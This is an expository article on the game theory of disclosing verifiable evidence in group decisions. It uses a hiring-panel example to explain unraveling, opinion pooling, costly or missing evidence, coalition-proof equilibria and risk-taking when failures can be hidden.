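# Incentives to disclose evidence in group decisions

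## Evidence, opinions and group decisions

In juries, company boards, hiring panels and committees of scientific advisers, members hold different facts relevant to the decision, and each chooses how much to disclose. Economists and game theorists study what a member gains by disclosing or withholding a fact, and how the others should interpret what they see. The modern literature starts with two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, about a single informed person trying to persuade someone else. It now also covers groups, votes and mechanism design, the study of which rules a decision maker should fix in advance.

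Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth form a hiring panel that must choose between candidates A and B. All three watched A give an excellent talk. Ines has also read a careless report that A wrote in an earlier job. Omar has a letter of complaint from A's last manager. Ruth has the file on a failing project that B turned round. Together they hold four relevant facts, and each holds two.

Ruth can hand over the file, or she can say that she leans towards A. The file is evidence, meaning information that its holder can show or withhold but cannot forge (economists also call it hard or verifiable information). Her stated leaning is an opinion, as is a forecast or a vote, because none of these shows the facts behind it. Anyone who privately holds evidence is an agent, and whoever turns the disclosures into an outcome is the decision maker. On a panel that votes, the same three people have both roles.

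The difference between evidence and opinion matters most when the speaker has a stake in the decision. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of the theory by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), gives the example of a lawyer who wants a ruling for the client whatever the client did. The judge learns nothing from the lawyer's assurance that the client is innocent, because a guilty client's lawyer would say the same. A dated receipt from another city is more informative, since a guilty client would probably not have one.

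### What an agent can prove

Each agent has a type, written t, which covers everything the agent privately knows, including which evidence the agent could show. Two people selling identical cars are different types if only one has kept the service record. Before anyone discloses anything, everybody assigns the same probabilities, called the common prior, to the possible types. People who later disagree therefore do so only because they have seen different things.

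The theory then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour and the beliefs follow from the strategies. Suppose Omar always reports complaints about candidates he dislikes and never about those he likes. In equilibrium Ines knows this, so when he reports no complaints about a candidate he likes, she doesn't treat it as a good sign.

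To describe evidence exactly, Ben-Porath and colleagues treat an event as a set of types. To prove an event is to show that one's own type lies in that set. E(t) is the collection of all events that type t can prove. If T is the set of all types, then proving T amounts to proving nothing, since everybody is in it. The collections have to meet two conditions. Evidence must be true, so t belongs to every event in E(t). It must also be consistent: if a piece of evidence leaves some type in the running, that type could have shown it too. (If that type could not have shown it, seeing it would have ruled the type out.)

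Suppose an agent either can play the piano (type p) or cannot (type n). A pianist can play a sonata, which proves {p}, or bang on the keys, which proves only T. A non-pianist can only bang on the keys. So E(p) contains {p} and T, while E(n) contains only T. An agent can prove the ability to play but not the lack of it, because a pianist can always choose to bang on the keys. Similarly, Omar can show his letter but cannot prove that he isn't withholding a second one.

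The assumption that people cannot forge evidence is less restrictive than it sounds, because a model can include people with forged evidence among its types. A house deed with someone's name on it then proves only that they have either owned a house or obtained a forged deed, so it is less informative than if forgery were impossible.

An agent who could show all their evidence at once would prove the intersection of the events in E(t), which is the set of types consistent with every piece of that evidence. If the agent can prove this intersection with a single disclosure, that disclosure is their maximal evidence. Normality is the assumption that every type can present its maximal evidence. The name comes from the term "evidentiary normality" in Bull and Watson's *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (2002). Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi had earlier called the same idea the full reports condition.

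The piano example satisfies normality, but a small change breaks it. Suppose there are four types: n plays nothing, c plays classical music, b plays blues and a plays both. The audition leaves time for only one piece.

| Type | Events the type can prove | All of them together | Can one piece prove that much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | T | T | Yes |
| c | {c, a} and T | {c, a} | Yes |
| b | {b, a} and T | {b, a} | Yes |
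| a | {c, a}, {b, a} and T | {a} | No |

With time for only one piece, an all-round pianist can play a sonata and look like a classical specialist, or play blues and look like a blues specialist, but cannot prove that they can play both. With time for two pieces, they can. Normality is therefore mostly an assumption about time and format, and it is reasonable for a panel with a free afternoon but poor for a witness with five minutes. Bull and Watson show that under normality a decision maker needs only a single-stage rule, while without it the rule may need up to three stages.

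### Why honest opinions are not enough

People who trust each other might hope to compare opinions without sharing the evidence behind them. The hiring panel example shows what can go wrong, and odds make the arithmetic easy.

A fact favours A by 4 to 1 if it is four times as likely to turn up when A is the better hire as when B is. If the odds start even and the facts are independent given who the better hire is, each new fact multiplies the odds by its own ratio. Suppose all three members watched A's talk, which favours A by 4 to 1, and each also has one private fact that favours B by 2 to 1. Every member then reaches odds of 4 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1 for A, and honestly says so.

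A vote now picks A unanimously. Averaging the three opinions gives 2 to 1 for A, and multiplying them, on the theory that separate judgements should reinforce one another, gives 8 to 1 for A. But the four facts together give 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ½, which is 2 to 1 for B. Everyone was honest and reasoned correctly. Multiplying the opinions counted the talk three times, once in each opinion, and each private fact only once, so the talk outweighed the private facts.

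Removing the talk's contribution twice corrects the error and gives (2 × 2 × 2) / (4 × 4) = ½. This is a special case of a formula that Dietrich (2004) derives in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*. For n people, the formula multiplies the probabilities they give to a hypothesis, divides the product by the (n − 1)th power of the probability that the shared facts alone would support, and rescales the results so that they add up to one across all the hypotheses. His example shows that the same opinions can justify very different conclusions, depending on what the shared facts support. Two people each think a hypothesis is 75 per cent likely. If their shared facts alone supported 10 per cent, the group should give it a probability of 98.8 per cent, because both have privately found strong support. If the shared facts alone supported 90 per cent, the group should give it only 50 per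 cent, because both have privately found reasons for doubt.

So opinions can sometimes replace evidence, provided that everyone also states, and agrees on, what the shared facts imply. But a group's evidence rarely divides neatly into facts that everyone knows and facts that only one person knows. Dietrich imagines a jury in which juror 1 heard the first witness, juror 2 heard the second and juror 3 heard both. The simple formula then counts each witness's testimony twice. His more general method handles this, but each subgroup with facts of its own has to meet, work out what its members have in common and agree on a probability for it. By then they have largely compared their evidence. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion: a kind of averaging suits people who all have the same information, multiplication suits people whose information is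 private apart from a common background, and the cases in between need something more complicated. Reasons help in those cases because they let listeners see which parts of two opinions come from the same source, an idea that *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) turns into a formal model.

Group members could exchange opinions instead of evidence, each revising their opinion after hearing the others' and then announcing it again. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two agents who do this may settle on a different probability from the one they would reach by sharing their information. Such cases have probability zero in the paper's model, but that is reassuring only for people who know how each other's information is organised.

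*Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) drops that condition. Three explanations of a phenomenon are equally likely at the start. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so together they have proved the first. Asked alone, each gives the first explanation a probability of ½. When they hear each other's figure, their conclusions depend on how much they assume their evidence overlaps. If both assume that they have ruled out different explanations, they become certain of the first. If both believe that they are relying on the same source, they stay at ½. If they treat every degree of overlap in between as equally likely, they end up at about 0.69. The evidence is identical in all three cases, and the experts could have settled the matter by each saying in one sentence what they had ruled out.

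Showing evidence helps only if enough of it comes out, though. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) model a group whose members vote, after which anyone who disagrees with the majority shows the items that support their own view. In their opening example, there are five items for the better option and four for the worse one. Two of the three members each hold two items for the better option and one for the worse, so the better option wins the first vote by two to one. The third member, who favours the worse option, then shows two items for it. Each of the others now has three items for the worse option and two for the better one, and switches. The group is now unanimous, so nobody shows the items for the better option. Bauer and Haret also find conditions under which large groups recover from such a reversal because nearly all the evidence eventually becomes public, but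 a panel of three does not have that protection.

### Reasons to withhold

The members in that example speak up only when they think the group is wrong, and none of them hides a fact out of self-interest. In other cases, people often do better for themselves by staying quiet, for four main reasons.

The most obvious reason people withhold evidence is that they want a particular outcome. A lawyer wants a favourable ruling, a seller wants a sale and a head of department wants a bigger budget, so each shows what helps and keeps back what hurts. But people can also withhold evidence without a selfish aim. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik in which an adviser and a decision maker both want the decision to match the truth but begin with different expectations. Suppose that Omar is convinced the panel's candidate is worth a high salary, while Ines, who decides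 the offer, expects the candidate to be worth much less. Omar finds a mediocre test score. It lowers his own estimate a little, but if Ines saw it she would cut an offer that he already thinks is too low. He therefore withholds the score because he wants the offer to be accurate.

A second motive is reputation. The file on B's rescued project may also show that Ruth let it fail. She may then want to keep the file hidden even if she does not care whom the panel hires. This problem is harder in teams, because one document can make one member look good and another look bad. If either of them can block its release, the good news about the first stays hidden along with the bad news about the second.

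Disclosing evidence also takes effort. Somebody has to find the letter, write up the reasons and sit through the argument that follows. That person does all the work, while everyone on the panel benefits from a better decision, so each member has reason to hope that a colleague will do it. Paying people for good forecasts doesn't solve this. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an expert who gives only a probability changes the listener's belief just as much as one who also explains it, with less effort. A payment for the explanation itself might work on an agent who is merely busy, but it would have to be very large to persuade the lawyer.

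The last motive is financial, since some agents earn money by knowing more than others and lose it when they share. In a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, a trader profits from the gap between the current price and what the trader knows. Posting the fact closes that gap. The trader can instead buy without explaining and leave others to guess the fact from the price, which they often cannot do. In one laboratory market that Osipov and Osipov describe, prices failed to pool the traders' private facts in half of the cases. The incentive reverses once the trader has bought, because the trader then wants everyone to see the fact so that the price rises.

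## Unraveling: why silence can reveal what is hidden

Withholding an unfavourable fact helps an agent only if the listener does not guess that it exists. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found conditions under which the listener always guesses, so even an agent with a strong incentive to hide facts discloses them all. The type with the most favourable information discloses it, then the type with the next most favourable, until nothing stays hidden. Economists call this reasoning unraveling.

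Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but the seller can leave the box unlabelled or write something vague. A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Grossman assumes that the seller has a monopoly and no repeat customers, because such a seller has the strongest reason to mislead.

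### Four candidates and a salary

Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth have chosen a candidate, Lena, and only have to set her salary. They think she is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, in tens of thousands of pounds. They want the salary to match her worth, so they offer exactly what they expect her to be worth. Lena knows her worth and wants as much money as possible. She can prove any true fact about her worth at no cost, and they know that she can.

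If the panel at first treats silence as uninformative, it offers a silent Lena the average, 2.5. Types 3 and 4 would both do better by proving their worth. If they do, only types 1 and 2 stay silent, and the panel should offer 1.5. But then type 2 also does better by proving her worth, so only type 1 stays silent, and the panel should offer 1.

People reason through all these rounds before Lena says anything. The rounds also leave out vaguer statements, such as evidence proving that she is worth either 2 or 4. Ben-Porath and colleagues' proof covers every possible statement by starting with the highest value.

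Type 4 can always prove that she is worth 4, and the panel never pays more than 4, so in any equilibrium she gets exactly 4. Her statement must be one that no other type can make, or the others would make it too and get the same salary. So when the panel hears type 3's statement, it knows that she is not type 4 and offers at most 3. Type 3 can secure 3 by proving her worth, so she gets exactly 3, and her statement must be one that types 1 and 2 cannot make, or they would copy it. By the same reasoning, type 2 gets 2, which leaves type 1 with 1.

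Milgrom has a shorter argument. No type can end up with less than she is worth, because she could prove her worth instead. The panel's estimates are right on average, so the average offer must be 2.5, which is also the types' average worth. Overpaying one type would therefore mean underpaying another, so the four offers must be exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### Sceptical beliefs

That rules out every outcome except full disclosure, but we still have to show that full disclosure is an equilibrium. Suppose the panel holds a sceptical belief, meaning it assumes that Lena is the worst type who could have made the same disclosure. It then offers 1 for silence, 2 for proof that she is worth "2 or 4", and 3 for proof that she is worth "at least 3". Evidence must be true, so Lena can't rule out her own type and never gets more than she is worth. She gets exactly what she is worth by ruling out every type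 below her. She needn't rule out the types above her, so if she is worth 3, "at least 3" does as well as "exactly 3".

In this model, the panel's scepticism is accurate. If the panel read a statement more favourably, the worst type able to make it would earn more than she is worth, which the proof has shown to be impossible. The panel must also act on proof when it sees it. Milgrom describes a case in which a buyer plans to order the same quantity whatever the salesman shows, so the salesman shows nothing, and neither gains by changing course alone. He sets this case aside because a buyer who saw precise evidence would want to act on it.

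Full disclosure doesn't require that Lena can prove every true fact. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that it is the only outcome exactly when each type can prove something that no worse type can prove, such as "I am at least this good". The result therefore depends on what the agent wants the panel to believe. If the panel pays more for people who can play the piano, pianists will play to prove that they can, and the argument holds. It fails if the panel pays more for people who can't play, because nobody can prove that they can't.

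Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the salesman's facts, say three out of ten. There is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the three most favourable, and the buyer correctly assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. His main result requires that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", which is harder to arrange. The next section covers a salesman who might have no data and so has an innocent explanation for silence.

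Grossman concludes that where sellers can't lie and disclosure costs almost nothing, adding a law that requires disclosure changes nothing, because sellers will disclose anyway. He limits this to facts that are easy to communicate and check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor can't easily explain a contribution to the study of ulcers to a patient who would need years of medical school to follow it.

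### Yes-or-no decisions

Now suppose the salary is fixed in advance and the panel decides only whether to hire Lena. This is closer to what most groups do, such as deciding whether to convict, fund or approve. If the panel hires Lena, it gains her worth minus her salary, and if it doesn't, it gains nothing. Lena just wants the job.

At a salary of 2.2, if nobody proves anything, the panel expects Lena to be worth 2.5 and hires her. Type 4 could prove her worth, but she already has the job and can't get more than that, so she has no reason to, and unraveling never starts. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the panel takes silence as a sign of type 1, it turns down silent candidates, so types 3 and 4 have to prove their worth to be hired.

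If the salary is 2.8, the average candidate is no longer good enough, so the panel would reject everyone if all candidates stayed silent. But types 2, 3 and 4 can all prove that they are worth "at least 2". Their average is 3, so the panel hires anyone who proves that much and rejects type 1.

| Salary | What candidates prove | Types hired | Lena's chance of the job | Panel's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
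| 2.2 | Exact worth | 3 and 4 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 2.2 | Nothing | All | 100% | 0.30 |
| 2.8 | Exact worth | 3 and 4 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 2.8 | "At least 2", if true | 2, 3 and 4 | 75% | 0.15 |

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, give a general test for equilibrium outcomes when the decision maker has a limited number of possible actions and the agent always prefers a higher one. An outcome that assigns one action to each type is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it meets two conditions. Every type must do at least as well as it would by proving everything, and the decision maker must be willing to take each assigned action knowing only that the agent is one of the types assigned that action. To produce such an outcome, each type proves only that it belongs to the group assigned its action, and the decision maker responds to any other statement with a sceptical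 belief about the agent's type.

They also compare the agent's results with what an agent could achieve by committing to a binding disclosure policy before learning their type. If the salary is 2.8, Lena's best policy would get types 2, 3 and 4 hired every time and type 1 hired a third of the time. The average worth of the people hired would then be exactly 2.8, and her chance of getting the job would rise from 75 to 83 per cent. The plan fails if the policy isn't binding, because type 1 would always make the disclosure that gets her hired, and the average would fall to 2.5, below the salary.

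The gap can be much larger. In Titova and Zhang's example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor held to a policy could get every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones convicted, or 60 per cent of all defendants. A prosecutor who picks the evidence after learning the truth would use the evidence that wins convictions against every innocent defendant, so the judge would stop believing it and only the guilty 30 per cent would be convicted.

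The gap comes from the one type that the ideal policy would admit only some of the time, and Titova and Zhang show that with two actions it is never larger than the probability of that type. The agent therefore loses almost nothing when there are many types and each is unlikely, and nothing when types form a continuum. Suppose Lena's worth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the salary is ¾. Candidates worth at least ½ prove only that, their average worth is exactly ¾, and the panel hires them. Lena's chance of the job is ½ instead of the ¼ she would have under full disclosure, and no policy could give her a better chance. The panel gains nothing on average from hiring these candidates, so it would do just as well to reject everybody without looking at their evidence.

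### Beyond two actions

The agent is guaranteed to do as well as under a binding policy only if there is a continuum of types and a choice between just two actions. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show how this guarantee can fail with a third action. In their example, a buyer can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants the product if expected quality is at least ½ and the add-on too if it is at least ¾. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and a smaller amount, p, from the product alone.

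When p is 0.5, the seller can still do as well as under a binding policy. Sellers with quality just above ¼ are grouped with the very best and sell the bundle, while those with middling quality sell the product alone. When p is 0.6, the ideal policy would put some sellers with quality above ¾ in the product-only group, but they would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle. The seller therefore earns about 0.609 on average in the best equilibrium, slightly less than the 0.6125 under the ideal policy but far more than the 0.40 under full disclosure. With three or more actions, Shishkin and colleagues find that the agent loses nothing if the rewards rise steeply enough towards the higher actions.

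In all their cases, full disclosure remains an equilibrium, and it is the best one for the decision maker. But the agent's best equilibrium also exists, as does one for every payoff in between. Even the buyer in Milgrom's model can end up less than fully informed if the product comes only in whole units. This weakens Grossman's legal conclusion, because a law that compels disclosure could give buyers information that sellers would otherwise withhold.

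A wide choice of actions doesn't guarantee unraveling either. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies decision makers who can tailor a price, policy offer or contract so finely that an agent who proves everything is left with nothing. For example, suppose a buyer's value for a good is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a seller with no costs sets the price. A buyer who proves their exact value is charged that value. If the buyer proves nothing and the seller treats this as uninformative, the price is ½. The buyer then gains 0.125 on average and the seller 0.25.

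The buyer and the seller can both do better with partial disclosure. Buyers who value the good at less than ½ prove it, and the seller charges them ¼. The others prove that their value is at least ½ and still pay ½. The buyer's average gain rises to about 0.156 and the seller's to about 0.313, because some buyers who would not have bought at ½ now buy at ¼. A sceptical seller assumes that the buyer has the highest value consistent with the disclosure, so a silent buyer would face a price of 1, and no buyer stays silent.

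Ali and colleagues prove that, in settings like this one, equilibria can come as close as one likes to any pair of average gains that some way of informing the seller could produce. Here those pairs give the buyer anything from 0 to 0.25, the seller at least 0.25, and the two together no more than 0.5. The theorem again requires a continuum of types, or many types that are each unlikely. It also requires that the agent never gain from full proof, so it doesn't cover the salary example, where type 4 gains a great deal.

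In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that people allowed to disclose their results would in practice have to. Unraveling gives that concern a theoretical basis. Ali and colleagues find that with a single insurer that can tailor contracts, the freedom to disclose could leave customers better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium arises.

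### Choosing between equilibria

When a model has many equilibria, much of the literature on evidence picks the one that is best for the decision maker. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, instead ask whether some group of types could announce that they will all change what they disclose. Only those types must be able and willing to join, and each of them must gain once the decision maker interprets the announcement correctly. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can do this.

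In one example, a centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country, and can prove it or say nothing. A voter gets 1 from electing the right challenger, 0 from electing the wrong one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. In the equilibrium that is best for the voter, the voter treats silence as a strong hint that, say, the left-wing challenger is the right one. The incumbent then loses even by staying silent, so may as well reveal the truth. But the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet whichever challenger is right, so the voter has no good reason to read silence as a hint. The incumbent could announce, "I'd say nothing whatever the truth was", and gain from it either way. This rules out every equilibrium except the one in which the incumbent stays silent and wins.

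Coalition-proofness doesn't always favour secrecy, though. In another example, an agent has high or low ability and an unrelated trait, A or B, and any information about the trait does harm. If everyone stays silent, everyone gets about 0.71. High-ability types can get 1 by proving their ability and revealing nothing about the trait, which leaves the others with 0. Agents who did not yet know their own ability would prefer that everyone stay silent, since this disclosure lowers the average to 0.5, but those with high ability disclose it once they know they have it.

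Some models have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Gieczewski and Titova construct one with three types, where type 1 can show either of two documents, type 2 only the first and type 3 only the second. If types 1 and 3 both show the second document, each earns 0.4. Type 1 would do better to join type 2 in showing the first, where each would earn 0.5. But then only type 3 would show the second document, which would be worth 0.9, so type 1 would want to switch back. This can't happen with only two types, and the paper gives several other conditions that guarantee a coalition-proof equilibrium.

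For simple yes-or-no decisions, the definition doesn't rule out any equilibria. In every equilibrium of the hiring example, the panel hires all candidates worth more than the salary, because they could always prove their worth. Only candidates worth less than the salary could gain from an announcement, and any group of them would be worth less than the salary on average, so the panel would turn them down. The definition therefore allows both full disclosure and the equilibrium in which nobody proves anything and the panel hires everyone. Which one occurs depends on how candidates expect the panel to interpret silence, and experiments have tested whether people really do assume the worst when someone stays silent.

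## When silence has an innocent explanation

The panel could assume the worst when Lena stayed silent, because it knew that she could prove her worth at no cost. Silence is harder to interpret when some candidates have no evidence, when evidence is expensive to provide, or when there is time to show only one piece of it. Some candidates can then hide bad news even from a decision maker who reasons correctly.

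### Candidates with no evidence

Managers often withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that they can do so because investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast at all. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected his analysis and found that when investors can't tell whether a manager is uninformed or hiding bad news, managers disclose only part of what they know.

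Suppose that Lena's worth, v, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q she has a file that proves it exactly. Otherwise she has nothing, and she can't prove that she has nothing. If the panel offers v* to silent candidates, those with files worth more than v* show them and those with files worth less do not. The silent group therefore mixes people who have no file with people who are hiding a bad one, and the panel should offer their average worth:

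v* = E[v | no evidence, or v ≤ v*]

Here E means the average over the candidates described after the bar. Candidates without a file make up a share 1 − q of the total and are worth ½ on average. Candidates hiding a file make up a share q·v* and are worth v*/2 on average. So

v* = [(1 − q)·½ + q·v*·(v*/2)] / [(1 − q) + q·v*]

Multiplying out gives q·v*² + 2(1 − q)·v* − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

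v* = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

The share of candidates who stay silent works out at √(1 − q).

| Chance of having a file | Salary for silence | Candidates who stay silent | Silent candidates who are hiding a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| ¾ | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The more likely a candidate is to have a file, the less the panel pays for silence, because a silent candidate is more likely to be hiding something. An accountant with no paperwork should expect more suspicion than a gardener with none, since accountants usually have paperwork. This hurts candidates who really have no file. When three in four candidates have one, every silent candidate gets 0.33, although those without a file are worth 0.5 on average and those hiding one are worth 0.17. As q, the probability that a candidate has a file, approaches 1, the salary for silence falls to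 0 and unraveling returns.

In the hiring examples, full disclosure was often only one of many equilibria. Here the salary for silence has exactly one possible value, whatever the distribution of worth. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) give a short proof in *Random Disclosure Costs*. As in Milgrom's argument, the average salary must equal the average worth. If two equilibria had different salaries for silence, nobody would earn less in the one with the higher salary for silence, and the silent candidates there would earn more, so the two average salaries could not both equal the average worth.

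Since v* depends on what the panel expects, outside news can lead a candidate to disclose evidence she had hidden. Suppose that half of all candidates have files and Lena's file proves that she is worth 0.35. She stays silent and gets 0.41. The panel then learns from another source that she is worth at most 0.6. The salary for silence drops to 0.25, so she now does better by showing the file, which reveals that she was hiding it. Jung and Kwon likewise infer that managers were withholding information if, after investors hear bad news elsewhere, they produce information showing that things are less bad than feared.

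The length of a silence matters too. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Hyun Song Shin of a manager who may receive proof of how the company's projects turned out, and who discloses successes as soon as possible and never discloses failures. Suppose a single project is as likely to succeed as to fail, with an even chance each month that proof reaches the manager. Investors should put the probability of success at 1/3 after one silent month, 1/5 after two, and 1/9 after three. A success disclosed in the first month therefore raises their estimate from 1/2 to 1, and one disclosed in the third month raises it from 1/5 to 1. If the law forced managers to disclose everything, a silent month would mean only that no proof had arrived, and the estimate would stay at 1/2. Shin discusses evidence that real share prices fit the model in which managers withhold failures better than the one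 with forced disclosure.

### When proof is expensive

Now suppose that every candidate has a file, and the panel knows it, but showing the file costs the candidate c. She may have to pay for certified copies, and a company that publishes a forecast may help its competitors. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) developed the standard models of this case. (When a cost falls on someone who shares the group's goal, the problem becomes one of free riding.)

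A candidate shows her file only if her worth minus the cost of showing it, c, is at least the salary she would get by staying silent. If worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and candidates worth less than k stay silent, their average worth is k/2, so that is their salary. A candidate worth exactly k does equally well either way, so k − c = k/2 and k = 2c. If c is 0.1, candidates worth more than 0.2 prove it and the others get 0.1. A candidate worth 0.15 stays silent because she would have only 0.05 left after proving her worth. The panel knows that she is hiding bad news but not how bad it is. If c is above ½, nobody proves anything.

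Being able to prove their worth makes candidates poorer on average here. The panel's offers still average 0.5, but 80 per cent of candidates pay 0.1 to show a file, which leaves an average of 0.42. If Lena could promise, before learning her worth, never to show a file, she would expect 0.5. But the promise wouldn't be credible, because she would break it if she learned that she was worth 0.9.

Another difference is that wider uncertainty about worth reduces silence when disclosure has a cost, but not when files may be missing. With a cost of 0.1, the cutoff stays at 0.2 if worth ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so the share of candidates who stay silent falls from 20 to 10 per cent. With missing files, doubling the range doubles v* and leaves the share of silent candidates unchanged.

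Bertomeu and colleagues put both cases into one model by letting the cost vary from agent to agent. Each agent knows their own cost and the decision maker does not. If P is the salary for silence, an agent discloses when v − c is at least P, so

P = E[v | v − c < P]

If disclosure costs everyone the same amount, the result is Jovanovic and Verrecchia's. If the cost is zero with probability q and infinite otherwise, the result is Dye's, because having no file is like having one that is infinitely costly to show. If the cost is proportional to worth, the result is George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which an owner can either keep a car that is worth more to a buyer or sell it at the price of an unexamined car.

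By their condition for unraveling, if the lowest possible worth is 0, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when the cost of disclosure never exceeds the agent's worth, apart from cases of probability zero. A fixed cost c violates this condition because some candidates are worth less than c. Missing files violate it too. A cost equal to 60 per cent of each candidate's worth satisfies it, because if the panel offers nothing to candidates who stay silent, every candidate prefers to prove her worth and keep the remaining 40 per cent.

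The condition makes full disclosure possible but does not guarantee it. In the same example, the panel could offer a salary of 0.5 for silence. Even the best candidate would keep only 0.4 by proving her worth, so everyone stays silent, and 0.5 is the right offer. To choose between equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues test whether agents can credibly propose a more favourable reading of silence, a criterion close to the coalition-proofness of Gieczewski and Titova. This test always selects the equilibrium with the highest salary for silence, so full disclosure survives only when it is the sole equilibrium. That would be the case if proof cost 40 per cent. The best candidates would then reject a salary of 0.5 and prove their worth, so the offer for silence would have to fall, and it would keep falling until it reached 0.

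Bertomeu and colleagues show that a positive disclosure cost does not always keep bad news hidden, although accounting research often assumes it does. Their example uses a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution and no worst value. For any cutoff in its lower half, the values below the cutoff average exactly 1 less than the cutoff. An agent at the cutoff therefore loses 1 by staying silent, and would disclose at any cost below 1. The loss is larger for cutoffs in the upper half, so with a cost below 1 there is no equilibrium in which some agents stay silent.

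They also test the theory on whether managers issued an earnings forecast, using 19,060 observations that each cover one company in one year. If the cost of disclosing were fixed, or if missing evidence were the only reason for silence, no manager would issue a forecast below a certain cutoff. In the data, managers issue many forecasts of bad news, although the average forecast is 0.21 standard deviations above what analysts expected. A cost that varies can explain both facts. The estimated cost averages 1.77 standard deviations of earnings news, with a spread of 4.04, so it is negative in about a third of cases. In those cases the manager gains something from disclosing apart from the share price, such as protection from lawsuits. These figures depend on the model, which infers the cost from who discloses, so the estimate also reflects anything else that affects that choice. The model also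 assumes that costs are unrelated to the news, and without that assumption the data fit a range of answers.

### Time to show only one thing

A seller may have plenty of evidence that is free to show, while the buyer has only a minute to look at it. Normality then fails, and the buyer can't treat each missing item as bad news, because even the best seller would leave out most of the evidence.

*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) builds on an example of Milgrom's to model a seller who can prove only some of what they know. Suppose a product has ten features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth the number of good ones. The seller has time to demonstrate one. In one equilibrium, the seller picks a good feature at random. The buyer's estimate of the product's worth then barely moves from 5, because a seller with ten features has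 at least one good one 1,023 times out of 1,024.

The other equilibrium is more informative. The features have an agreed order, perhaps the order on the box, and the seller demonstrates the first good one. If that is feature 1, the buyer learns nothing about the other nine and estimates 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. If it is feature 3, the buyer infers that features 1 and 2 are bad and estimates 1 + 7/2 = 4.5. If it is feature 10, the buyer infers that the other nine are bad and estimates 1. The seller has no reason to depart from this rule, because showing a later good feature would lower the buyer's estimate and the earlier features are bad, so the seller can't demonstrate that they are good.

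Job references work similarly. If applicants normally name their latest manager, a hiring panel may try to guess why one of them named an earlier manager instead. The panel can infer something about the missing letter only because both sides know the convention.

Without such a convention, a rule can help. Fishman and Hagerty find that limiting a party's choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative. Suppose a regulator lets the seller demonstrate only feature 1 or feature 2. Even if the seller chooses at random when both are good, the buyer's estimate is now about 5.3 after a demonstration and 4 without one. Under this rule one seller in four has nothing to demonstrate, whereas almost every seller could demonstrate something if all ten features were allowed. The buyer therefore learns more than in the equilibrium where the seller picks at random from all ten.

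### Choosing worse projects

So far, the agent's worth was fixed before disclosure. Often the agent has influenced it, and someone who expects to be able to hide failures has a reason to take more risks. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) study this in *Disclosure and Choice* by adding an earlier stage to Dye's model, in which the agent picks a project that the observer cannot see. With probability q, the agent later receives proof of the result and can show or hide it. The agent wants the observer to think well of the result.

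Suppose one project always pays 4, and another pays 6 or 0 with equal chance, so it is worth 3 on average. If the observer expects the safe project, they take silence to mean that no proof arrived and assume a result of 4. But the agent can then secretly switch to the risky project, show proof of a 6, and stay silent about a 0, which the observer will take to be a 4. This raises the agent's average payoff from 4 to 4 + q, where q is the probability that proof arrives, so the agent never chooses the safe project for certain in equilibrium.

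When q is ½ or less, the only equilibrium is the one in which the agent takes the risky project and the observer expects it. If q = ½, the observer estimates 2 after silence, because some silent agents are hiding a 0. Switching to the safe project would give the agent 4 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 3, which is no better than the risky project. With a smaller q the switch is worse, because the agent can prove the 4 less often. The agent therefore averages 3 and bears the whole loss, because the observer correctly expects the risky project.

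The agent receives either the true result or the observer's estimate after silence, whichever is higher. A failure therefore can't lower the agent's payoff below that estimate, while the agent gets the full benefit of a success. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that, among projects with the same average, the agent avoids the clearly safer ones, and will accept a somewhat lower average to get more risk.

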